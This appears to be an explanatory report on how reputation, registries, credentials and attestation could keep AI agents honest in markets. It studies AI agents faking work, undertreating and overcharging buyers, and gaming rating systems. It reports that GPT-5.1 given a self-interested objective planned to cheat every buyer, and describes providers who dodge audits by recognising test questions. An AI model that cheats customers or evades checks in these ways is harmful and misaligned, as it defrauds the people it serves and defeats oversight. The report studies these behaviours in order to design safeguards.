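Friedman and Resnick concluded that reputation can still sustain "quite a lot, but not complete cooperation" when names are free. Hu and colleagues nevertheless cite them as proof that cooperation collapses under that condition. Hu and colleagues also infer from Cheng and Friedman's theorem, which covers only symmetric scores, that no Sybil-proof score can exist for AI agents.

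Someone could also reproduce a trusted agent by querying it many times, then alter the copy and run it under another name. The copy might win trust because it behaves like the original, but it would start without a record, so buyers who rely on ratings would treat it as a newcomer.

Hu and colleagues want to replace reputation with limits and monitoring that work before an agent can do harm. One of their proposals would tie an agent's identity to its configuration, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation. This makes sense only if an unchanged configuration's record is worth something, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reputation cannot apply at all.

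A full reset would also be expensive for honest operators. If a data-checking agent had to return to the introductory price after every update, it would lose 5.56 in income each time, and its operator might put off useful repairs. A marketplace could instead tell buyers what had changed and let the operator keep its own record.

### Agents with no principal

Hu and colleagues answer several of these objections. They say that a company's reputation works because shareholders can lose wealth, executives can go to prison and employees can lose their jobs. They think ordinary marketplaces work because manufacturers are liable for defects and their goods do not change silently. They accept that models that keep learning could remember punishment better, but argue that such models would also be less predictable.

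They concede a good deal in their reply about companies, because if human owners can give a company a reason to protect its name, they can do the same for an AI agent they own. The remaining dispute is over how many agents will have such owners.

Hu and colleagues expect that, over time, fewer agents will have an identifiable operator who can bear the consequences of their conduct. They describe three stages. In the first, which includes many agents today, such an operator exists. In the second, chains of delegation are longer, and the nearest human may take the blame for conduct they barely understood or controlled. In the third, the agent has no principal, for example because it was abandoned while still running or because another agent created it. Hu and colleagues point to agents on blockchains that already control their own wallets, but they do not measure how common such agents are.

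The law has little experience with the last stage. A law article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) observes that for two thousand years, corporations and other non-human legal persons have worked through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. Some AI agents have no identifiable developer or operator. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) warns that harmful acts on a blockchain may be impossible to trace to a particular agent because participants use pseudonyms.

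An agent with a hidden owner differs from one with no owner, because a hidden owner still collects the profits and so loses by ruining a valuable name. Friedman and Resnick's permanent pseudonyms rely on this to work without revealing who anyone is. But secrecy makes it harder to sue the owner or to connect a new name with an old one.

An agent that pays for its own computing could also have something to lose, if its choices take future income into account. An abandoned agent will behave the same after customers leave if no one collects its earnings and its instructions give them no weight. Buyers can still use its reputation to avoid it, but reputation cannot improve its conduct.

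### A legal owner behind each agent

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", to ensure that every agent has an owner. AI agents run the company, and its human owners must disclose their identities. It can hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued.

The proposal addresses the problems of "thin" and "thick" identity. Thin identity links an AI system's act to a human who may be responsible. Thick identity groups a changing set of models and copies into units with stable goals, so that a penalty reaches the unit that misbehaved. Arbel and colleagues consider thin identity insufficient because owners cannot foresee or supervise everything their agents do.

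The company would act through a cryptographic key. The AI manager that holds the key could give other agents limited permissions. For example, one instance might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. A seller or bank would check that the permission covers the deal and would not need to know which copy was asking. The company would be responsible for anything its agents did with its credentials, so it could not blame a copy that had since disappeared.

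Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop because the company needs money and computing. A manager that gives power to an agent with different goals may lose those resources, so it has a reason to choose and monitor agents carefully. Companies that do this badly should run out of resources and close. But this is a prediction about a kind of company that does not yet exist, and a badly run one could harm many customers before it closed.

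The simpler parts of the proposal matter more for reputation. The company would keep its name through every change of model, as a firm does through changes of staff. Public ownership records would let buyers connect a new company to its owner's earlier ones. Arbel and colleagues doubt that owners would create companies without limit, because each would need registration and capital. Those costs work like Friedman and Resnick's entry fee, and they must rise with the gains from cheating. A cost of 5.56 deters resets after ordinary data-checking jobs. On the job twenty times as large, a sham saves 100, so a new company would have to cost at least 111.

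Arbel and colleagues also favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than they put into the company. In the earlier example, a sham on the large job left the agent 64 better off even after it lost all its future business. Under limited liability, that temptation would remain unless the company held more than 64 that the cheated buyer could claim. Courts can sometimes reach an owner's personal assets if a company has too little capital or serves as cover for fraud, but the buyer would have to sue.

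In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Arbel and colleagues predict that counterparties will prefer such companies because they can check that an agent has authority to deal and that someone solvent stands behind it. They would still make registration compulsory in fields such as finance and healthcare.

Arbel and colleagues compare their plan with a bill that Argentina's government sent to its Congress on May 29, 2026. The bill would create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents and make the companies pay for harm their agents cause. Each company would have to include the word "Automatizada" in its name. They say the bill has no registry linking agents to companies, no cryptographic keys and no requirement to disclose owners. A cheated buyer might have a right to compensation from one of these companies but be unable to find out which one.

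## Registries, credentials and portable records for agents

That buyer could use a public registry to find out which company to pursue. Several groups are building registries for agents, along with digital credentials that an agent can show before a deal. These schemes may certify four things: who stands behind an agent, what that party has authorised it to do, how the agent treated earlier counterparts, and which model, instructions and tools it uses.

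Most credentials certify an agent's identity or authority, and neither shows that the agent is honest. A data-checking agent could prove that a named firm owns it and has authorized it to sell checks, and still deliver a fake one. The proof still helps, because a cheated buyer knows whom to blame and the firm can't easily return under a new name. But to judge how the agent is likely to behave, a buyer needs a record of its past jobs and some assurance that it will have the same configuration for the next one.

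### What the main schemes certify

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. The ID would contain or link to a description of the system, any certifications and reports of earlier incidents. It could also name the agents that created the instance and those it created, so investigators could trace a scam call from a sub-agent back to the user who started it. Chan and colleagues compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the aircraft's maintenance history.

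A buyer can rely on such an ID only if nobody has altered it, its claimed author really issued it, it belongs to the agent presenting it, and the buyer trusts the author. Digital signatures and similar tools help with everything except trust in the author. Even a trustworthy author can make mistakes or let the information go out of date. For example, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that describes the system.

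*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) focuses on what an agent is authorized to do. It extends the login standards that already let a calendar app read a traveller's flight bookings. One digital token describes the user and another describes the agent. The user then signs a delegation token, which links the two and states what the agent may do and when the permission expires. An airline could check all three tokens before selling a ticket, and a spending limit would no longer depend on the agent obeying its prompt.

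A2A, a protocol from Google that lets agents find one another and exchange tasks, uses "Agent Cards", public files that list an agent's skills and how to reach it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that A2A covers how agents communicate and leaves trust to be handled by other means. The Agent Name Service, a proposed directory modelled on the internet's domain name system, would link an agent's name to a certificate so that others can check who controls the name.

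Payment companies mainly want to know whether a person approved an order. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for online login, announced on April 28, 2026 that it was working on agents that log in and pay on people's behalf, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. The FIDO Alliance says members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair its authentication working group, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments working group. Google contributed its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), and Mastercard contributed a framework called Verifiable Intent.

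A new version of AP2 lets an agent make pre-approved purchases while its user is away, such as buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale (Nawrocki, 2026, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). By September, Ant International, Visa and Mastercard were working to make such protocols compatible (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). Neither development certifies an agent's conduct, so a shopper's agent that routinely made false refund claims could still show valid authorisation for every order.

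ERC-8004, a standard for public agent registries on blockchains, does set out to record conduct.

| Scheme | Who stands behind the agent | What it may do | Past conduct | Running configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance IDs (Chan and colleagues) | Optional | No | Reported incidents | Described, not proven |
| Delegation tokens (South and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | Described, not proven |
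| A2A Agent Card | Only what the card declares | No | No | No |
| Agent Name Service | Whoever controls the name | No | No | No |
| AP2 and Verifiable Intent | The user who approved the purchase | Yes | No | No |
| ERC-8004 | A wallet address | No | Ratings from clients | Optional, through validators |

### How ERC-8004 works

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single company can erase old entries. ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, on January 29, 2026. It specifies separate registries for identity, reputation and validation.

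The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes it. The first draft of *ERC-8004*, by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), mentioned transferable ownership only as a possible future direction. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, made each identity a non-fungible token, a unique digital item that its owner can sell or give away. Existing wallets and marketplaces can therefore display and transfer agents without new software. Platforms also use transfers to register agents in bulk for other people. Xiong and colleagues found that an account linked to the platform Nookplot had transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to different addresses.

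Someone who buys an agent's identity also gets ratings that somebody else earned. The contract clears the agent's payment address when ownership changes, but the old feedback remains. One programmer objected in the *ERC-8004* discussion forum that agents "don't guarantee the same outcome when purchased or traded". An owner who plans to leave may still behave honestly to get a good price for the identity, as a business owner might before selling a firm's name. People dealing with the agent can protect themselves by checking the public ledger for a recent transfer.

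According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), a feedback entry identifies the agent and the client's wallet address, and gives a number with up to two tags, such as "quality" or "speed". The entry can also link to a longer report and include a hash, a short digital fingerprint that exposes any later change to the report.

Anyone with an Ethereum wallet may write an entry, except the agent's owner and the addresses the owner has approved to manage the agent. Only the client that wrote an entry can revoke it, and the revoked entry stays visible. Anyone may attach a response to an entry, so a seller could show that it had paid a refund.

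In the later draft, scores had to be between 0 and 100, and clients needed the agent's signed permission to leave a score. The deployed version dropped both rules. A seller can no longer block a client's score by withholding permission, but people who never hired the agent can now rate it.

Quicknode, which sells blockchain services, argues that an ordinary platform can invent good reviews or delete bad ones, while nobody can secretly remove an entry from the public ledger. This protects entries once they are written but doesn't ensure that they are true.

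The validation registry would record independent checks of an agent's work. Under Ethereum's draft standard, the agent's owner or manager asks a validator of their choice to check a job, and the validator returns a result. Validators could repeat the work with their own money at stake, examine a cryptographic proof, or rely on secure hardware. The standard does not set validators' pay or penalties, which are left to others. Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of this registry on the three blockchains they studied.

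### What the public records contained

Xiong and colleagues collected every ERC-8004 identity and reputation event on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the standard's launch on each blockchain to May 13, 2026. They also retrieved fee and payment records and the files that the events linked to. The data covered 173,473 registrations and about 155,000 feedback entries.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
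|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback after removing flagged entries | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The second row counts agents that declare a service, so the share with a working service may be lower. Many registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53 percent of agents had no link to a description.

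To find Sybil reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to the one that first sent it money, and flagged wallets that shared a source. A shared source doesn't prove common control, since one company might fund wallets for many independent customers. But reviewers in the largest groups also moved from agent to agent, reusing the same scores and tags. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times.

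The flagged entries had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain, counting only agents that also had unflagged feedback.

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that a score must meet before buyers can trust it, and found that ERC-8004's raw averages meet none of them.

1. **The ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.** The number field holds ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100, yes-or-no answers and even revenue in dollars. Some reviewers used the tag "review" for scores out of 5 and others for scores out of 100.
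2. **A few dishonest entries cannot move the score very far.** The most-rated agent had 1,552 entries with an average of 99.9. Because the contract hardly limits the numbers, a single entry of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero.
3. **Each rating comes from a real dealing.** Between 98.7 and 100 percent of entries on each blockchain included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.
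4. **Manipulation costs more than it can gain.** On all three blockchains, one more top rating is enough to lift the median agent's average above 90. On Base this costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent had received $0.70 in payments.

Capping each rating at 100 would stop the single extreme entry but not repeated top ratings. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 needs ten more ratings of 100 to reach an average of 90. Those ten ratings would cost its operator less than 3 cents at the median fee on Base.

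ERC-8004 includes a warning against simple averages over all reviewers and leaves other services to choose whose ratings to count. Quicknode, for example, gives less weight to wallets with little history. Such filters resemble the asymmetric scores that Cheng and Friedman showed can resist Sybil identities. But filtering can't supply missing honest ratings, and most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base had no feedback left once flagged reviews were removed.

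The number of registrations has continued to grow. An updated version of *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted 530,266 on 16 blockchains by September 1, 2026, but still found limited economic activity. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that most feedback comes from ordinary wallets and that registered agents rarely rate one another. Because so little money is at stake, these records cannot show whether a good rating would keep an agent honest when cheating pays well.

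### Making ratings harder to fake

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a settled payment or a verified task. This would exclude most current reviewers, since only 6.2 percent of those on Base had made a payment of the relevant kind during the study. But an operator can still hire its own agent from a second wallet and leave a positive review with proof of payment. The operator loses the commission on each fake job if it goes through a marketplace that charges one, but only the transaction fees if it pays directly on a blockchain.

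They also suggest limiting the total influence of reviewers who share a source of funds. An operator could get around that limit by funding each reviewer's wallet from a different source, although this would take more effort than funding them all from one account.

Another recommendation is to make it expensive to influence an agent's reputation, for instance by requiring reviewers to put down a deposit that they lose if someone successfully disputes their rating. This would discourage fake praise, but it could also discourage honest complaints, since a cheated buyer would have to risk more money to post one.

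Deposits from sellers avoid that problem. But if a buyer can prove only one sham in four, a data-checking agent that gains 5 from each sham must stand to lose at least 20, twice the price of the job. The deposit must also grow with the number of jobs in progress, since an agent that fakes a hundred at once gains 500.

Independent validation provides better evidence than a customer's opinion, but it can cost as much as the work itself. If a validator repeats a data check at a cost of 6, the check and its validation together cost 12, which is all the job is worth to the buyer. Validating a random fifth of jobs costs much less. If validators always recognise a sham and buyers never do, the lowest price that keeps an agent honest at *d* = 0.9 is 8.78. Validation adds an average of 1.20 per job, for a total of 9.98.

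These random checks work only if the seller cannot choose which jobs to submit. Ethereum's draft lets only the agent's owner or manager request validation, so a dishonest seller could submit its honest jobs and leave out the sham ones. A marketplace or buyer would need the power to choose both the jobs and the validator, since a seller could otherwise hire a friendly validator.

Buyers can also limit how much they spend based on a reputation score. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that the registry sets no limit, so a purchasing agent that decides whether to pay directly from the score may risk any amount. A spending cap for unfamiliar sellers would limit the buyer's losses even if every rating were fake.

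### Tying a record to a configuration

Genuine ratings can still mislead buyers if the agent has changed since it earned them. A signature shows who holds a key, but not what software the key holder is using. One programmer complained in the *ERC-8004* forum that an agent's signature does not cover its language model. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains that an agent can present a valid credential while running a compromised model.

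A technique called attestation can fill this gap. The system computes a hash of each part of an agent, such as its model, code and instructions, and compares it with the hash of the approved version. If anyone changes a word of the instructions, the hashes no longer match. A counterpart can check the match without reading the instructions, so the operator can keep them secret.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) tested this approach in a simulation. Before running an agent, the system compared the agent's model, tools and prompt hash with the approved ones, and stopped if anything differed. However, the simulation did not check the host computer, and the same process took the measurements and checked them. An outside buyer would need evidence from something the operator does not control.

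Secure hardware can provide that evidence. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that can issue signed proof of the code it is running. *AI Identity* explains that a counterpart can verify this proof without access to the machine. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a system whose signed reports cover the model, the agent's code and the user's inputs. The system saves time by measuring only the new parts.

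*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) warns that even an agent on secure hardware can acquire new tools without telling anyone. It proposes adding a certificate with a hash of the agent's list of skills to the A2A Agent Card. A buyer could then see whether an agent that earned its record by checking files had since gained the ability to send payments.

Many operators rent a model from another company and cannot inspect the hardware it runs on. The provider can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a dishonest provider could recognise test questions and answer those with the advertised model, or mix answers from both models to confuse an auditor. An operator may therefore certify, in good faith, a configuration that it is not using.

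*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to detect, from the text of responses alone, whether a provider has substituted another model for the one it advertises. The method measures how surprising each response would be if the advertised model had written it, then counts the responses that are unusual under every legitimate setting. An auditor needs a large sample because a single response isn't enough to establish that a provider occasionally uses another model. Honest providers also use different settings, which makes substitution harder to distinguish from legitimate variation.

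Attestation shows whether an agent has changed, so buyers can tell whether its past ratings still apply. It does not show that the agent is honest. An agent instructed to skip half of every file would pass each check as long as those instructions stayed the same.

If a full reset is too hard on honest operators, marketplaces must also decide how much an approved change to an agent should affect its record. Chan and colleagues suggest giving a fine-tuned system a new identifier that links to the old one, so buyers can see both the change and the earlier history.

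Buyers could then discount the old record instead of discarding it. In the earlier example, they would pay up to 11.98 for a check from an agent with ten honest jobs and 7.20 for one from an unknown agent. If they think there is a 25 percent chance that an update has made the old record irrelevant, they would pay up to about 10.78. A corrected spelling mistake in the prompt would justify a much smaller discount than a new model. Some agents add to their memory after every job, so a marketplace that treated each new memory as a new configuration would never build up a record for them.

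### Who keeps the record

The company that runs an ordinary marketplace holds the ratings, so an agent that moves elsewhere may have to start again as a newcomer. This gives the marketplace power over the agent and can weaken the agent's incentive to be honest. Suppose a data-checking agent charges 6.56, the lowest honest price at *d* = 0.9 with certain detection, and the marketplace then raises its fee by 0.50 a job. If the agent cannot pass the fee on to buyers, its future jobs are worth only about 0.50, while it would gain 5 by delivering a sham. If agents could take their ratings with them, rival marketplaces could attract them with lower fees.

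An agent could instead carry its own credentials. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes replacing a single score with a collection of signed credentials, each for a particular kind of work. *AgentReputation* (2026) would also record how someone verified the work, which would help a buyer distinguish a translation that an expert had reviewed from one that a customer merely liked. Recording this would also make it less useful for an agent to inflate its reputation with easy tasks, a tactic that *Intelligent AI Delegation* identifies.

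An agent can leave out its bad references. A buyer who sees twenty favourable credentials cannot tell whether the agent did twenty jobs or a hundred. Portable records therefore need a count of all jobs, or a register that the agent cannot edit. ERC-8004 offers such a register on each blockchain, but an agent may register on several. Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between the same agents' scores on different blockchains. The standard also does not verify an agent's claim that two registrations are both its own.

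*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would link an agent's registrations on different blockchains into one identity, with its owner's signature confirming each link. The identity would be non-transferable, so nobody could buy a good record. But if linking is voluntary, an operator can link its well-rated registrations and leave out the one where it cheated. Preventing this would require identifying which agents belong to the same principal or operator.

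That knowledge threatens the privacy of the people and firms that use agents. Chan and colleagues warn that shops and advertisers could follow an ID from one dealing to the next, much as they use cookies to follow people across websites. A long-lived shopping agent's record could reveal much about its owner's preferences, and governments could force companies to disclose who was behind an ID. Services might also rank users by their agents' histories and unfairly refuse to serve some users.

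Disclosing a firm's dealings is harder to undo on a public ledger. If every rating needs proof of payment, a competitor can see which wallets hired a data-checking agent and when. Anyone who connects a wallet to a firm can then see the firm's earlier purchases from that wallet too.

South and colleagues recommend credentials that disclose only what a particular deal requires, and separate ones for work and personal use. An agent could prove that its principal had authorised a purchase of up to 100 without revealing the principal's other business. But if the agent could choose which parts of its record to disclose, it could also hide complaints. A marketplace could prevent this by computing and signing a summary of the full record. Buyers would learn how many jobs the agent had done and how many ended in a proven complaint, but not who its customers were. They would have to trust the marketplace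 to count correctly.

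## Cheating that the buyer cannot detect

Even an honest count of proven complaints leaves out cheating that customers never noticed. How much they miss depends largely on what the agent sells. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as clothes, which people can inspect before buying, from experience goods, such as wine, which they can judge only after trying them. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even afterwards. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives the example of a taxi ride in a strange city, where the passenger can't tell whether the driver took the shortest route.

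A seller of search goods has little opportunity to cheat, because the buyer can inspect them before buying. A seller of experience goods can cheat a buyer once, but then risks losing that buyer and anyone the buyer warns. Someone who has bought a sham credence good may be satisfied, come back for more and leave a top rating. Data checking becomes a credence good when missed errors rarely come to light. If buyers detect fewer than 9 percent of shams, then at *d* = 0.9 no price they would accept keeps the agent honest.

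An agent that books flights sells something close to a search good, since the traveller sees the times and the fare before paying. Advice, research, code review and diagnosis are closer to credence goods. Customers often hire an agent for these jobs because they lack the knowledge to do the work themselves, so they also struggle to judge the result.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, distinguish three ways to cheat in such markets. Undertreatment means doing too little to solve the customer's problem, overtreatment means doing more than the problem requires, and overcharging means billing for more work than the seller did. An agent could do any of these:

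| Service | Undertreatment | Overtreatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Skims the code and misses a security flaw | Recommends a needless rewrite | Runs a quick scan and bills for a full review |
| Research | Reads too little to answer the question | Buys data that the question doesn't need | Reads five papers and bills for fifty |
| Financial advice | Overlooks a tax problem | Recommends needless trades | Reuses a template and bills for a tailored plan |
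| Fault diagnosis | Treats a symptom and leaves the cause | Replaces a working part | Resets a device and bills for a repair |

Undertreatment and overtreatment waste resources. Overcharging only moves money from the buyer to the seller, although buyers who fear it may leave the market.

### A market in which only the expert knows the problem

Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model shows what an expert seller gains from each kind of cheating. A buyer has either a minor or a major problem, with equal odds, and does not know which. The expert can tell at no cost. The minor treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only minor problems, while the major treatment costs 6 and solves both kinds. The treatment is worth 10 to the buyer if it solves the problem and nothing otherwise. A buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

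Four experts compete for four buyers by posting whole-number prices for the two treatments. A buyer who picks an expert must accept that expert's treatment and bill. If all experts were honest, each visit would create an average surplus of 10 − (2 + 6)/2 = 6, or 24 for the whole market.

Without safeguards, a self-interested expert always provides the minor treatment and charges the major price, *P*. This solves the problem half the time, so the buyer gains 5 − *P* on average and enters only if that is at least 1.6. The highest whole-number price the buyer will accept is therefore 3. Competition can't push the price lower, because an expert charging 2 would earn nothing.

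**Verifiable treatment.** If buyers can see which treatment they received, the expert must charge the price for that treatment. It then provides whichever treatment has the larger markup over cost, whatever the buyer needs, so buyers can predict what it will do from its prices. An expert that charges 3 for the minor treatment and 7 for the major one earns a markup of 1 either way and has no reason to cheat. Its buyers gain 10 − (3 + 7)/2 = 5 on average, compared with 3 if it always sold the major treatment and 2 if it always sold the minor one at those prices.

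**Liability.** If the expert must solve the problem, it uses the cheapest solution that works and always charges the major price. Its average cost is 4, so competition brings the major price down to 5.

| Safeguard | Minor and major price | Buyer's average gain | Expert's gain per buyer | Whole market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any, 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Verifiable treatment | 3, 7 | 5 | 1 | 24 |
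| Liability | Any, 5 | 5 | 1 | 24 |

In theory, then, either safeguard is enough for the full gains from trade. Letting buyers recognise experts from one round to the next adds little if everyone knows which round is the last, because of backward induction. Dulleck and colleagues found an exception in competitive markets without safeguards, where some experts may charge 5 and treat buyers well in the early rounds. This is because a buyer choosing among equally priced experts loses nothing by returning to one that served it well.

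### What people did

Dulleck and colleagues tested these predictions with 936 students, who played for 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four buyers. They varied liability, verifiability, competition and whether buyers could recognise sellers, which made 16 versions of the market. Buyers who could recognise sellers knew only about their own past dealings with each one.

In the basic market, where each buyer met one randomly chosen seller, liability worked much as predicted. It raised the share of buyers who traded from 45 to 82 percent, and the share of possible gains from trade achieved from 18 to 84 percent. Verifiability had almost no effect. Under it, 50 percent of buyers traded and the market achieved 16 percent of the possible gains. Sellers set equal markups only about 4 percent of the time, and even those who did often overtreated their buyers.

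Many sellers were more honest than the theory assumes. With no safeguards at all, 27 percent provided the appropriate treatment in every round.

Reputation mainly helped sellers. In the basic market without safeguards, making sellers recognisable increased trade from 45 to 63 percent and cut overcharging from 88 to 62 percent, but sellers still undertreated 56 percent of buyers with major problems, compared with 53 percent when they were anonymous. Buyers trusted recognisable sellers more without getting better treatment, and earned an average of 0.75 a round, less than half of what they would have made by not trading.

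Huck, Lünser and Tyran had found much larger benefits from reputation in experiments with experience goods. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because buyers in those experiments always discovered cheating. The way information spreads may matter less, since Huck and colleagues found that showing buyers a seller's whole history worked no better than leaving them to rely on memories of their own dealings.

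### What GPT-5.1 did

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both experts and buyers. They gave experts either no objective or one of three: maximising their own payoff, fairness between themselves and the buyer, or maximising the total payoff of both.

The first 600 markets lasted a single round. Without safeguards, buyers went only to experts that maximised the total payoff. These experts charged average prices of 2 and 6, which matched the costs of the two treatments and left no profit on honest work. Self-interested experts and those with no objective planned to undertreat and overcharge every buyer they could. Under liability, all buyers entered the market. Experts with no objective charged them 8 on average, which left buyers with a gain of 2 instead of the predicted 5.

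Under verifiability, the buyers judged the experts' incentives poorly. Self-interested experts set average prices of 5 and 9, which removed the reason to cheat by making the markups equal, but every buyer refused. Buyers accepted average prices of 4 and 7 from experts with no objective, although those prices made the minor treatment more profitable for the expert. Buyers could expect to gain only 1 by accepting those prices, less than the 1.6 they would get for staying out.

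Erlei and Meub then ran markets of 16 rounds, with 15 markets in each condition. They left out liability, which had already solved the participation problem. This table covers competitive markets without safeguards and includes Dulleck and colleagues' results for people. The first figure in each cell is for anonymous sellers and the second for recognisable ones.

| Sellers | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Possible gains achieved |
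|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73%, 85% | 73%, 64% | 79%, 62% | 13%, 14% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 77%, 88% | 100%, 87% | 62%, 100% | 47%, 78% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 67%, 78% | 100%, 100% | 99%, 95% | 50%, 19% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 100%, 99% | 2%, 5% | 4%, 21% | 89%, 85% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 100%, 100% | 6%, 3% | 7%, 7% | 87%, 85% |

The objective mattered far more than reputation. Telling experts to care about fairness or the total payoff almost eliminated undertreatment, while making them recognisable had small and inconsistent effects. The table counts only completed sales. When plans for buyers who went elsewhere are included, experts with no objective were about 6 percentage points more likely to plan to undertreat, and 2 points more likely to plan to overcharge, if they were anonymous.

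The last column is less reliable than the others as evidence about reputation. If self-interested experts undertreat everyone and half of all problems are major, the rates of trade in the table imply gains of about 21 percent with anonymous experts and 25 percent with recognisable ones, but the simulation recorded 50 and 19 percent. Buyers in the anonymous markets seem to have had many more minor problems, which would explain most of the apparent harm from reputation. The same calculation for experts with no objective gives 25 and 36 percent, so much of their apparent improvement may also be luck. The figures for people are not strictly comparable either, because human sellers also received 1.6 when they stayed out.

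Undetectable cheating can't fully explain why reputation did so little here. An honest expert never failed, so a buyer who paid for treatment and still had the problem knew that the expert had undertreated it. The buyers had a record of their own payoffs, but they mostly chose by price, and nearly all were buying by the fourth round. Human buyers reacted more strongly to undertreatment. In the basic markets without liability, 57 percent bought again in the round after good treatment, compared with 32 percent after undertreatment.

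These results come from one model that was told to play a role and find a strategy. Each buyer also saw only its own history with each expert, so an expert that cheated one buyer looked no worse to the other three. A shared record might have helped, but only if the buyers had used it.

The honest experts that maximised the total payoff lost between 0.8 and 1.1 a round on average, which no business could sustain. An operator would need to combine concern for the customer with prices that cover costs.

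### When an honest expert tries to look honest

Pooling buyers' bills could reveal overcharging that no single buyer can detect. In the model, an honest expert charges for the expensive major treatment half the time, so only about one honest expert in a thousand would charge ten buyers in a row for it. But if buyers distrust experts who often recommend the major treatment, an honest expert has a reason to recommend it too rarely.

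*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) showed that this incentive can destroy all the gains from trade. Its example is a car mechanic, but a code-review agent could face the same situation. Suppose the agent recommends either a small patch or a complete rewrite, and each is right for half of its customers. A customer gains 2 from the right advice and loses 3 from the wrong advice. Good agents share their customers' gains and losses, while bad ones always recommend a rewrite. Each customer hires the agent once and sees its past recommendations, but not whether they were right.

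Each rewrite in an unbroken series doubles the odds that the agent is bad. If 1 percent of agents are bad, the chance reaches about 84 percent after nine rewrites, and customers won't hire the agent even if they expect good agents to give honest advice.

1. Suppose the agent has recommended eight rewrites in a row, and the next customer needs one too. A ninth would end its career. Recommending a patch would hurt this customer, but it would prove that the agent isn't bad.
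2. At *d* = 0.9, a good agent recommends the patch. Doing so costs it 5 now, the difference between gaining 2 and losing 3, but preserves future gains worth 18.
3. The customer foresees that the agent will recommend a patch whatever the code needs. Such advice loses the customer 0.5 on average, so nobody hires an agent with eight rewrites.
4. The eighth rewrite now ends the agent's career, so a good agent recommends a patch after seven. The reasoning continues back to the first customer, who hires nobody.

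An honest agent has only a 1 in 256 chance of meeting eight customers in a row who need rewrites, but that possibility is enough to close the market.

*Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a formula for how patient the agent must be for this to happen, assuming that customers always hire an agent once they know it is good. In this example, *d* must exceed 5/7. Without that assumption, customers may sometimes hire the agent, but its average gain still falls towards zero as it becomes more patient. This is the opposite of the guarantee for patient sellers, because the honest action sometimes looks bad, and customers who stay away learn nothing more about the agent.

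Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, worked out when the result holds. It still holds if later customers get imperfect information about how the advice turned out. It fails if they can fully observe the agent's conduct, including how its advice depends on what the code needs. A good agent can also avoid this outcome by paying early customers enough to make hiring it worthwhile, since a bad agent in this model never does so.

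A large enough group of agents committed to correct advice also restores trade. In the code-review example, customers hire an unknown agent if more than 20 percent of agents give the right advice regardless of the effect on their reputation. Developers could help by training models to give advice this way. However, Ely and colleagues show that when committed and bad agents are both rare, committed agents must far outnumber bad ones to restore trade.

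Ely and Välimäki proved that long-term customers can also avoid the problem. Forgetting old recommendations helps less. Sperisen (2018), in *Bad Reputation Under Bounded and Fading Memory*, found that when customers see only recent history, bad reputation still arises if that history is long. A short history avoids it only because customers never learn enough to change their decisions.

The complete collapse may be rare in practice. In *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, Grosskopf and Sarin (2010) found in a laboratory experiment that reputation seldom hurt the long-run player, and that concern for others outweighed concern for reputation when the two conflicted. An AI agent strongly instructed to protect its ratings might behave differently.

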